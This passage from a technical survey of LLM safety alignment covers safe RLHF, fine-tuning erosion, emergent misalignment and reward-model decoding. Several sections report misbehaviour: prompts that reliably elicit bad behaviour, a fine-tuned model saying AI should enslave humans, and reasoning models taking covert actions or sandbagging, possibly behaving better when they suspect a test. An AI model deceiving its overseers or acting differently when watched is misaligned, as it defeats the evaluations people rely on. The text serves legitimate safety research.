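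Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B at δ = 10%, and no run returned an unsafe model. By the Clopper-Pearson interval, zero failures in 30 independent runs put the true failure rate below about 12% at 95% confidence. This is consistent with the theorem, but the experiment is too small to test it closely. Every candidate passed, so the procedure never returned "no solution found", and the experiment gives little evidence of how often a team would get that result.

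HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF were compared on Llama-3.2-3B at five limits from 0 down to −12, with one run each. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF met the three easier ones and missed −9 and −12. HC-RLHF's extra caution did not make its replies less helpful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's reply more helpful 55 times and Safe RLHF's 30 times, and rated HC-RLHF's reply more harmless 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times. On Qwen2.5-3B, where both methods gave safe replies, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's reply higher in 92% of cases.

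### What the average leaves out

An average can hide rare but severe failures. The proof also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as the test set, which Chittepu and colleagues say may fail because language shifts and adversaries adapt. A smaller assumption is that the average cost follows a normal distribution. This is reasonable for thousands of replies unless rare, extreme costs dominate, and Hoeffding's inequality removes the need for it when costs have known bounds.

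The cost model is the weakest part. Like a reward model's scores, its costs have no fixed zero point, so comparisons alone cannot determine which cost separates harmless replies from harmful ones. Safe RLHF adds loss terms that push the costs of harmful replies above zero and those of harmless replies below it. HC-RLHF drops those terms, so a cost limit of 0 has no fixed meaning until someone checks it against human labels.

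Comparison data can also mislead about whether a reply is safe in absolute terms. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, had GPT-4o-mini relabel PKU-SafeRLHF, a widely used public dataset. In 82% of the pairs, GPT-4o-mini labeled the reply that people had marked as safer as unsafe.

Safe RLHF's extra terms do not fully solve the problem either. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that k replies to a prompt give k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safe-or-unsafe labels. With five replies, there are ten comparisons and five labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels, and a harmless reply can be scored as unsafe because the others are even more harmless. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character might pick a lock, and the reply suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. Safe RLHF's cost model scored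 this reply as unsafe.

Pandit and colleagues therefore train the cost model directly on safe-or-unsafe labels, and it agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time. They also fix λ instead of adjusting it, and apply the penalty only when the average cost is over the limit. A model that exceeds the limit by ε incurs a penalty of λε but can raise its reward by at most the reward's full range, so the optimal model exceeds the limit by at most that range divided by λ. This bound is again on average cost, and it applies only to the exact optimum, which real training may not reach, whereas the HC-RLHF test works for whatever model training produces. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model's replies in about 60% of comparisons.

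### Can some prompt always bring a behaviour back?

A limit on an average says nothing about the worst prompt. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that for fine-tuned models the worst prompt is very bad. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores every sentence from −1 to +1 for a given behaviour, such as politeness, and treats the language model as a mixture of two components:

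P = α · P_bad + (1 − α) · P_good

Safety training makes α, the weight of the bad component, small. The theorem needs two further conditions. The bad component must have an average score of at most γ, a negative number, after every possible prompt. It must also differ from the good component by a KL divergence of at least κ per sentence. Then, for any small ε, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and that prompt needs no more than

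(1/κ) · [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

sentences. The reason is Bayes' rule. The model treats the prompt as evidence about what kind of text it is continuing, and each sentence can multiply the odds of one component over the other. The weight α therefore enters only through its logarithm. With κ = 5 and ε = 0.1, a bad component with a weight of one in a million gives a length of 3.5 sentences. If further training makes the weight a thousand times smaller, the length grows to only 4.9.

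The theorem applies only to models with a component that stays bad, so it proves less than the summary people often give, that "any behaviour with a non-zero probability can be brought out by some prompt". If a model writes a bad sentence 1% of the time, whatever came before, no prompt can raise that probability above 1%. This model has no component that stays bad. Its chance of writing n bad sentences in a row shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed α fits. For a similar reason, the theorem would not apply to a model that slips and then corrects itself.

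The main question is therefore whether real models contain persistent bad components. Wolf and colleagues argue that they do, because training text comes from many sources, each fairly consistent in tone and attitude, and a model has to learn to continue each in its own manner. As evidence, they show that the internal representations of Llama models cluster by whether the input displays a behaviour or its opposite.

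Nobody can extract the true components of a model, so their main experiments use stand-ins. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to be disagreeable and compared it with the ordinary chat version. As the prompt grew, the chat model's outputs converged on those of the disagreeable copy within about three sentences, close to what the formula predicts. Starting the prompt with an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. Across the behaviours tested, they estimate α at between about one in 70 million and one in ten trillion.

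The experiments show that the mechanism can occur in a real model, but they cover one family of models from 2023 and attitudes such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration. They are therefore weaker evidence about the behaviours that safety training targets most strongly.

Wolf and colleagues also found that κ was about five times larger in the chat model than in the pretrained model. They conjecture from this that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

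One possible defense is to limit the length of prompts, since a better-aligned model takes a longer prompt to misalign. This is impractical because the required length grows only logarithmically, and a useful assistant can't refuse prompts of five sentences. Picking the best of n replies increases the required length by only ln(n)/κ sentences, or about one sentence for 100 replies at κ = 5. A more promising defense is to put a filter outside the model, which the theorem does not cover. Another is to train models to recover after a reply starts to go wrong, which would undermine the theorem's assumption of a component that stays bad.

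### Why safety training stays near the start of a reply

Standard safety training does little to teach a model to recover once it has started a harmful reply. In 2024 Qi and colleagues reported that the training's effect is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply, a pattern they called shallow alignment. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B using harmful requests. The KL divergence between the safety-trained model and the base model was about 1.8 at the first tokens of the reply and fell to about 0.5 at later ones, so late in a reply the trained model still predicts much as the base model does.

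*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the size of the training signal. A base model may rarely open with a refusal, but once a reply has begun with an apology and "I cannot", it already predicts the rest of the refusal well. Fine-tuning on a refusal minimises −ln p for each token, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The derivative of this loss with respect to the token's logit is p − 1. This is −0.98 for an opening token with a probability of 2%, and −0.05, about 20 times smaller, for a later token with a probability of 95%. Training therefore changes how the reply opens and leaves the rest almost as it was.

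The formal version assumes that, after some position, the base model gives each correct next token a probability above 1 − ε. Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradient of the next-token probabilities is then smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the logits depend on the weights. For ε = 0.005, the bound is a tenth of C. The result covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO. In DPO, the later tokens of the harmful reply are predictable too, so training does little to make them less likely.

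To check the assumption, Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful reply, and measured the probability that two Llama base models assigned to each token in the replies. The probabilities rose sharply after the opening and then levelled off around 0.5, not near 1. At p = 0.5 the training signal is still about half its maximum. The argument therefore explains why later tokens contribute less to training, but it does not show that they contribute almost nothing. The proof also covers only the start of training.

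Bach and colleagues give a second reason, which may explain part of the rest. Every later prediction depends on the early tokens, so weights that shape the opening receive a training signal from many more positions than weights that matter only late in the reply.

### Training that reaches deeper

If shallow alignment comes from a weak signal, engineers can try to strengthen the signal where it is weak. Lyu and colleagues train the model to return to a refusal after a partial reply has turned harmful, at whatever position that happens. Even a simple version of this made the models they tested more robust. Bach and colleagues look for tokens that the base model still favours more than the safety-trained model does, and penalise them in further training. Most of these tokens are punctuation and formatting. The researchers report that attacks on Llama and Qwen models succeeded 48% to 98% less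 often.

Kumar and colleagues keep the standard DPO loss but change the order of the examples. Before any safety training, they have the model answer each prompt and measure whether its answer is closer to the safe or the unsafe reply in the dataset. A pair of replies counts as easy if the model's answer is already close to the safe one. They then train the model in three stages, from easy to hard, gradually adding harder pairs within each stage. The model produced by each stage becomes the reference model for the next.

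They then measured how much training had suppressed unsafe text at each position. For every token in 200 unsafe replies, they took the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability before training to its probability after. Between positions 20 and 100, the average was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged method. Standard DPO therefore reduced the probability of a typical unsafe token in that range by a factor of about 27, and the staged method by a factor of about 8,000.

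The models' behaviour also improved. On three sets of harmful requests unlike the training data, harmful replies fell from 23.5% under standard DPO to 9.9%, averaged over three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. The success rate of five known attacks fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. Scores on two general ability tests changed by at most about three points, and the models still almost never refused harmless requests.

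A harmful reply rate near 10% is a large improvement but far from a guarantee. The experiments also used models whose original safety training had been removed. The ordinary releases already refused most harmful requests, so they had little room to improve. Changing the reference model between stages also has a drawback, because the penalty no longer ties the final model to the original. One of the three models began to lose quality from over-optimisation, so Kumar and colleagues shortened its training.

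### Why later fine-tuning erodes safety

Even deep safety training must hold up after customers modify the model. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. They tested each model as released and after extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 refusals. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each version answered. LoRA fine-tuning leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

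| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| with 256 refusals | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| with 10,000 refusals | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| with 256 refusals | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
| with 10,000 refusals | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

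A perfect score before fine-tuning therefore did not protect a model, but the training settings mattered a great deal. Training all the weights on 100 examples also lowered the released Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 14 points, which suggests that the update was rather forceful. LoRA left that score almost unchanged and did much less damage to safety, at least with few examples.

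One explanation is elasticity, an idea from Ji and colleagues (2024). They argue that a fine-tuned model tends to revert towards its pretrained behaviour, and that this tendency grows with the size of the dataset that produced the behaviour. Pretraining uses far more text than safety training, so almost any disturbance to the model favours the pretrained behaviour.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning pulls a safety-trained model back toward its pretrained version. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen in different ways from a set of 15,000. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 2.1% to 12.7% with randomly chosen examples, to 18.4% with those that produced the largest gradients, and to only 5.8% with those that produced moderate gradients. The large-gradient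 examples also left the model closer to its pretrained version (a KL divergence of 0.14, against 0.18 for the moderate-gradient ones) and further from its safety-trained version (0.25 against 0.17). Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

These measurements are consistent with elasticity but do not establish it. The large-gradient examples were mostly tasks with very short answers, which clash with a chat model's wordy style. Training on them may weaken the model's chat habits in general, and its refusals may weaken too. The finding is useful either way, because a customer can leave out such examples without any safety data.

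*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* offers a second explanation, based on the shape of the loss. It argues that safety depends on a small number of directions in the space of weights, along which even small changes do great damage. Because there are billions of weights, the first step of fine-tuning on an unrelated task should almost never push in those directions. But as the weights move, the paper argues, the direction of steepest improvement turns, and it can turn towards the sensitive directions.

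Fine-tuning on a new task can damage safety even if it initially leaves the weights that safety depends on unchanged. Suppose a model has a weight a that helps with the new task and a weight s on which safety depends. Both start at 0, and the task's loss is −a + a·s. The gradient with respect to s equals a, so training changes only a at first, but s begins to move as soon as a grows. After a short training time t, a is about t and s is about −t²/2. If the damage to safety is 50·s², it is about 0.00125 at t = 0.1 and 0.02 at t = 0.2, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 16.

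The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the damage early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. This would explain why safety seems to hold and then suddenly collapse, and why steering the first updates away from sensitive directions gives only temporary protection. One condition is that the new task bends the training path towards the sensitive directions, which need not be true of every task. The experiments confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions but did not test the fourth-power law.

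The degradation measured in the paper varies widely. A judge model scored replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Fine-tuning all weights on 100 maths problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 1.24 to 3.42. The same training raised Llama-3.2-3B's score only from 1.11 to 1.38, and with LoRA its score did not rise. The paper calls degradation inevitable under its conditions, but these results show little or no degradation with some models and methods, at least in short runs.

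Guo and colleagues also measured curvature and found that safety training had made the loss about 100 times flatter across most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then made it 11 times steeper in part of the last layer, but only 1.2 times steeper for science questions. Much of the fragility may therefore arise during the later fine-tuning.

They also found that the damaged model still retained information about what to refuse. Copying the last layer's activation from the safe model into the damaged one restored 97% of the lost preference for refusing. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to 0%, and after fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 were enough. Even starting the reply with "I'm sorry" cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with 10,000 refusals, as expected if safety depends on the opening tokens.

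The damage is easy to repair, but someone has to notice it first. A certificate from the HC-RLHF test applies to one set of weights, so a customer who fine-tunes the model needs to run the test again with new prompts.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on bad examples in one narrow area can change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, described in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws and did not disclose them to the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect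 largely disappeared. The misalignment therefore seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, and not on the flawed code alone.

Fine-tuning on bad advice can also make a model more harmful. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* reports that LoRA training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.2-3B's harmfulness score from 1.11 to 4.71, almost as high as training on openly harmful examples (4.89). Bad medical advice raised it to 2.46. The tests used general harmful requests, not questions about money or health.

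Researchers at OpenAI have linked emergent misalignment to internal features that correspond to personas (characters the model can adopt). This resembles the mixture in Behavior Expectation Bounds. If a model contains something like a malicious character, narrow training on malicious examples could make that character more prominent across all tasks. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* instead attributes the spread to overlap between the fine-tuning update and the directions on which safety depends. Its overlap score separated most harmful datasets from harmless ones when all weights changed, but not with LoRA, which produced the most extreme result. Neither account yet lets developers reliably predict which datasets will cause the problem, so testing only the new task is not enough.

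### When models recognise the test

All these measurements assume that a model behaves in a test as it does in use. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, examined that assumption in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in an evaluation. They trained OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to consult written principles against such behaviour before acting. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

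A thirtyfold reduction on unfamiliar tasks is strong evidence that training changed behaviour. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the models were more aware of being tested, and more common when they were less aware. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the reduction.

Tests can greatly underestimate how often a model takes covert actions if the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but takes covert actions 5% of the time when it does not suspect a test. Testers will measure a rate of 0.5%, but the rate will be 5% in ordinary use, where the model has no reason to suspect a test.

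A model's ability to recognise tests also affects formal guarantees. The HC-RLHF proof requires test prompts to come from the same distribution as prompts in use, and prompts that a model can identify as a test do not meet that condition. A random sample of real user requests would meet it, because nothing would distinguish the test from ordinary use. But the most dangerous situations are rare in such a sample, so testers have to construct them, and a model is most likely to recognise constructed situations as tests.

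## Choosing and steering outputs with a reward model during decoding

Engineers can also use a reward model without fine-tuning the language model. During decoding, the software uses the reward model to score whole replies, parts of replies or single tokens, and favours those with high scores. Engineers can replace the reward model at any time, but every answer takes more computation.

### Best-of-N

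In best-of-N, the reference model generates N complete replies to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the software returns the reply with the highest score.

In the running example, the harmful reply has the lowest score, so best-of-4 returns it only if all four samples are harmful. The probability of that is 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million. It fails to return the honest reply only if none of the four samples is honest, which happens with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general formula for replies with distinct scores:

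p_N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

F(y) is the probability that a single sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores lower than y. The last column of the table shows what happens if the reward model wrongly gives the flattering reply a 3.

| Reply | Reference model | Best-of-4, correct scores | Best-of-4, flattering reply scored 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 94% | 9% |
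| Flattering but wrong | 45% | 6% | 91% |
| Harmful | 5% | 0.0006% | 0.0006% |
| Average true reward | 1.35 | 1.94 | 1.09 |

With the wrong score, best-of-4 does worse than no selection, which is reward over-optimisation without any training. Even best-of-2 lowers the average true reward, to 1.29. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so the result would be the same whether the flattering reply scored 2.1 or 30. The exponential tilt also depends on the size of the gaps between them.

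### How far best-of-N can move the model

Best-of-N returns one of N samples from the reference model, so no reply can become more than N times as probable as it was under that model. This limit holds for every prompt and every reward model.

It also keeps the KL divergence below ln N, and a closer calculation gives a lower figure. Suppose every single reply is very improbable and no two have the same score. Let u be the share of the reference model's probability that lies on lower-scoring replies, so that u runs evenly from 0 for the worst reply to 1 for the best. Selection multiplies the probability of a reply at rank u by N·u^(N−1). The average logarithm of that factor, taken over the replies that best-of-N returns, is

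KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many researchers, including Gao and colleagues, have treated it as exact. In the running example with N = 4, the formula gives 0.64, while the true divergence is 0.47. As N grows, the honest reply becomes almost certain and the true divergence levels off at ln 2, about 0.69, but the formula keeps rising. The formula is close to the true divergence when replies are long. If no reply has a probability above δ, the two differ by at most 2N(N − 1)δ.

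The same paper proves that best-of-N beats a fresh sample from the reference model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, as judged by the reward model. The fresh sample is one more draw from the same model, and each of the N + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best. With N = 100, the win rate can therefore reach 99% at a KL divergence of no more than 3.6, which helps explain why this simple method is hard to beat.

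### Guiding each token

Best-of-N spends most of its computation on replies it throws away. Token-level guidance produces only one reply and adjusts the probabilities as it goes. For each candidate token, the software computes

score = ln p_ref(token | text so far) + w · r(text so far, with the token added)

where w sets the strength of the guidance. Softmax then makes each token's probability proportional to p_ref · exp(w · r). This is the exponential tilt again, applied to one token at a time, with w in the place of 1/β.

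The reward model r now has to score a reply that has barely begun, which is difficult. The decoder instead needs a value function, which predicts the finished reply's reward from the part generated so far.

Suppose each reply in the running example is two tokens long. The honest reply starts with "One", as in "One problem is", and the other two start with "Nice". After "Nice", the reference model gives the flattering reply 90% of the time and the harmful reply 10% of the time. A value function that predicts the average final reward assigns a value of 2 to "One" and 0.7 to "Nice". With w = 1, the guided model starts with "One" 79% of the time.

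The tilt over whole replies would give 75%. The figures differ because the exact calculation averages exp(reward) over all continuations, whereas this value function averages the reward itself. A real model has far too many continuations to sum over, so token-level methods only approximate the tilt, and guarantees for the tilt do not carry over to them.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, compared three ways of scoring partial replies. ARGS (alignment as reward-guided search) uses an ordinary reward model trained only on finished replies. PARGS trains a reward model on partial replies but gives each one the label of the whole reply, so a sensible opening counts as bad if the reply went wrong later. Controlled decoding, in its CD-Q version, trains a value function to estimate the expected future reward.

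On 1,024 test prompts, all three methods made Llama-3.2-3B's replies less harmful but also less helpful than without guidance, as scored by separate reward and cost models. CD-Q produced the least harmful replies and also did best when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

Autoregressive reward models avoid the mismatch. Such a model is a language model, and a reply's reward is the sum of the log-probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. Engineers can train it on ordinary comparisons of whole replies, yet each token has its own share of the reward, which the decoder can add directly to that token's score. One run of the reward model scores every possible next token, whereas ARGS has to score each candidate separately.

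Guidance can do better than it did in this comparison. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, found that ARGS raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 44.1% to 51.4%. But with a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, ARGS lowered accuracy from 39.5% to 37.3%.

### Selecting block by block

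Block-wise search chooses among pieces of text longer than a single token but shorter than a whole reply. The software samples several versions of the next block of tokens, keeps the one that scores best and continues from there. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) score the partial replies with process reward models, which evaluate a reply before it is complete.

Sampling three versions of each of four blocks and keeping the best of each uses as many tokens as sampling three complete replies, but it optimises much more strongly for reward. Each block can become up to three times as probable, so a whole reply can become up to 3⁴ = 81 times as probable, compared with 3 times under best-of-3. The reward model also has to score the candidates after every block. Greedy selection may keep a high-scoring opening that has no good continuation.

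Quamar and colleagues draw more samples for the opening blocks of a reply, for example 6, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 3 for every block. They compared this front-loaded search with best-of-30, using equal compute, on eight models and four tasks covering harmlessness, film reviews and school mathematics. GPT-4.1 judged each method's replies against those of the unguided model, and the front-loaded search had the higher win rate in 31 of the 32 model-task pairs. On harmlessness with Llama-3.1-8B, it won 78% of the time, compared with 69% for best-of-30. Distributing the samples evenly did less well, and concentrating them at the end did worst. This fits the finding that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens, although the pattern also appeared in mathematics.

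All these methods are slow. Lin and Zhang timed them on 100 prompts with an 8-billion-parameter model. With replies of at most 150 tokens, best-of-64 took 201 minutes and ARGS took 212. Of two block-wise methods, CARDS took 92 minutes and CBS took 327. On MMLU-Pro, where answers are longer, best-of-64 needed about 13 minutes per question.

### What an imperfect reward model costs

The KL bound does not measure how good the chosen reply is. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study how good that reply can be when the reward model makes mistakes. They define two quantities for a fixed prompt.

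The first is the reward model's mean squared error on replies sampled from the reference model:

ε² = average of (r̂(y) − r*(y))² over y from p_ref

Here r̂ is the reward model's score and r* the true reward, both on a scale from 0 to R_max.

The second is coverage. Take some better model p* as the standard to aim for. The coverage coefficient is

C = average of p*(y) / p_ref(y) over y from p*

The coefficient C is 1 if p* equals the reference model and grows as good replies become rarer under the reference model, so a high C means poor coverage. In the running example, the reference model gives the honest reply half the time, so if p* always gives that reply, C is 1/0.5 = 2. If the reference model gave it only 1% of the time, C would be 100.

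Huang and colleagues prove that no way of choosing replies can escape the combination of these two. For any selection method and any feasible C of at least 16, there is a case with coverage coefficient at most C and reward error ε² in which the method's average true reward falls short of p*'s by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²)

The bound arises because the average error can be small even when the error on rare replies is large. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the good replies make up 1% of the reference model's output, and the reward model misjudges only those replies, by 0.2. Its mean squared error is then only 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004. With C = 100, the formula gives a shortfall of at least 0.05. This is a worst case, and a reward model whose errors lie elsewhere may do much better, but ε² alone is not enough to determine whether it will.

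### Why best-of-N gets worse beyond some N

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the shortfall. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, with rewards from 0 to 1, it is

C/N + √(N · ε²)

The first term is the risk that none of the N samples is good, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the risk of picking a reply that the reward model overrates. It grows with N because best-of-N can make any reply up to N times as probable, including those with the largest reward errors. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the expression is 1.03 at N = 10, 0.20 at N = 100 and 0.33 at N = 1,000.

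If the reward model overrates even a single bad reply, best-of-n sampling can return that reply more often as n grows. Suppose the reference model gives a worthless reply once in 1,000 samples and the reward model ranks it above all others. Best-of-4 returns it 0.4% of the time, best-of-100 9.5% and best-of-1,000 63%.

Even with the ideal N, best-of-N may fall short of what is possible. The upper bound on its shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), where ε is the reward model's typical error, while the lower bound for all methods shrinks in proportion to ε. If ε became 1,000 times smaller, the upper bound for best-of-N would shrink only 100-fold. Huang and colleagues construct cases showing that this rate cannot be improved for best-of-N. In practice, a team also cannot know the ideal N, which varies from prompt to prompt.

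However, a well-chosen N achieves the better rate if every reply is at most a moderate number of times as probable under p* as under the reference model. This includes tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, since p* can then be the reference model restricted to its right answers.

### Pessimism instead of a maximum

InferenceTimePessimism, the alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, separates two jobs that N does at once in best-of-N: finding good replies and limiting over-optimisation. It aims at the distribution

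p(y) = p_ref(y) · max{0, (r̂(y) − θ)/β}

where β sets the caution and θ is the threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the best distribution if the penalty for leaving the reference model is the chi-squared divergence, half the average of (p/p_ref − 1)², instead of the KL divergence. A reply's probability now grows in a straight line with its score instead of exponentially, and replies that score below θ get no probability at all.

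The algorithm needs only samples and scores:

1. Draw N replies, score them and compute θ from the scores.
2. Go through the replies one by one, accepting each with a probability proportional to max{0, (r̂(y) − θ)/β}.
3. Return the first reply accepted. If there is none, return one more sample unfiltered.

With correct scores and β = 1, the target distribution in the running example gives the honest reply a probability of 76%, the flattering reply 24% and the harmful reply 0%. With ten candidates and θ known exactly, the algorithm's last step would still let a harmful reply through about once in a million times.

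If the reward model now scores the flattering reply 3, the target at β = 1 gives that reply a probability of 71% however many samples are drawn, whereas best-of-10 already returns it 99.7% of the time. At β = 4, the flattering reply's probability falls to 53%, the honest reply has the other 47%, and the average true reward is 1.47, above the reference model's 1.35. Pessimism limits how much the reward model's mistake can be amplified, but does not correct it.

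For this algorithm, the shortfall is at most a constant times

√(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β

once N is large enough, roughly R_max/β. Setting β to ε/√C makes all three terms equal and matches the lower bound up to a constant. The guarantee then holds however many more samples the software draws. Choosing this β requires knowing C and ε, which nobody does, so engineers have to tune it. Sampling from the exponential tilt by the same accept-or-reject method would be hopeless for small β, because it needs about exp(R_max/β) samples. At R_max/β = 20, that is nearly 500 million.

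Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N and InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with checkable answers. They generated about 20,000 answers per problem and drew random subsets. With OASST, a weak reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, the accuracy of best-of-N first rose with N and then fell, while its reward-model score kept rising. The accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism did not fall.

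The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the reference model, Mistral-7B, at N = 8,192. The reward models are in order of size.

| Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12% | +4% |
| GEMMA-RM | +22% | +25% |
| LLAMA-RM | +58% | +57% |
| ARMO-RM | +64% | +53% |

Pessimism prevented harm when the reward model was poor and reduced accuracy somewhat when the reward model was good. The comparison somewhat favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β but did not tune N for best-of-N. They report that the two methods perform about equally well when N is tuned, as their theory predicts for answers that are either right or wrong. The experiment therefore confirms that best-of-N can over-optimise, but it does not test the case in which pessimism should have a lasting advantage.

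### Judging by comparisons instead of scores

One of the same researchers has since questioned whether squared error is the right measure. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) point out that doubling every score changes the squared error but not which reply best-of-N picks. Training on comparisons doesn't provide a reward model with true numerical rewards, so its distance from them is hard to interpret.

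They measure the reward model by how often it misorders two typical replies, and the result by its win rate against the reference model. In the running example, 45% of pairs contain one honest reply and one flattering reply, and the faulty reward model misorders all of these pairs.

On these measures, best-of-N is optimal when N is well chosen, and the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse. Too large an N still causes over-optimisation, so Sriraman and Block add a different penalty on replies that are rare under the reference model. They prove that, with this penalty, the win rate no longer declines as N grows.

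The two papers do not contradict each other, because their results concern different measures. The difference matters for safety because a win rate counts a slightly worse reply and a catastrophic one as one loss each. Sriraman and Block also show that a small ordering error does not guarantee a high average true reward. A team that mainly wants better answers can reasonably tune best-of-N by win rate, but one worried about rare disasters needs a measure that accounts for their severity.

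### Adding a safety cost

Chittepu and colleagues propose Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), which uses during decoding the same score that Safe RLHF maximises in training: reward − λ · cost. Best-of-N then picks the reply with the highest score. At λ = 0.6, for example, a reply with 5 more points of cost than another needs 3 more points of reward to get the same score.

The software calibrates λ automatically. It samples 20 replies to each of 2,000 prompts, scores them, and estimates the average cost under the exponential tilt for a given λ. That average can only fall as λ rises, so a binary search can find the λ at which it meets the limit τ. To be cautious, Chittepu and colleagues repeat this on 10,000 random resamples of the data and take a λ near the top of the resulting range. The calculation takes about two minutes, and changing the safety limit requires no retraining.

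They swept the limit for Llama-3.2-3B with best-of-20:

| Cost limit τ | Calibrated λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.0 | 0.6 | −4.13 |
| −4.5 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.0 | no solution | – |

The measured cost stayed within every limit that had a solution. At a limit of −4.5, λ is so large that helpfulness hardly counts, and at −5.0 the reference model does not produce enough low-cost replies to choose from. Selection cannot change which replies the model produces, though further fine-tuning could.

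In the comparison on 1,024 prompts, LARA with best-of-20 balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best among the decoding methods, but fully fine-tuned Safe RLHF did better still. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, changing λ made almost no difference to best-of-20. GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness were strongly correlated (0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models), so Chittepu and colleagues argue that it merges the two into general quality. They may be right, but the reward and cost models they prefer come from the same line of work as the method, and human ratings would be better evidence.

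The formal guarantee is weaker than the measurements. With enough prompts and enough replies per prompt, the calibrated λ is probably close to the ideal one, but the margin of error contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the scores. Even if rewards and costs only ran from −1 to 1, with λ at most 1 and β = 1, the margin with 20 replies per prompt would be over 300, which is useless for a λ between 0 and 1. The theory also covers the exponential tilt rather than best-of-20, which only resembles it. A team that wants a firm limit on average cost could run the held-out safety test from HC-RLHF on LARA's output, though that test also relies on the cost model.

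### Learning to choose without a given reward model

All the results so far take the reward model as given. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study when labelled data alone is enough for a system to learn to choose well. In their setting, every reply is either acceptable or not. Each training example consists of a prompt, k replies from the reference model and labels that mark the acceptable ones. They assume that the reference model gives an acceptable reply with probability at least γ on essentially every prompt.

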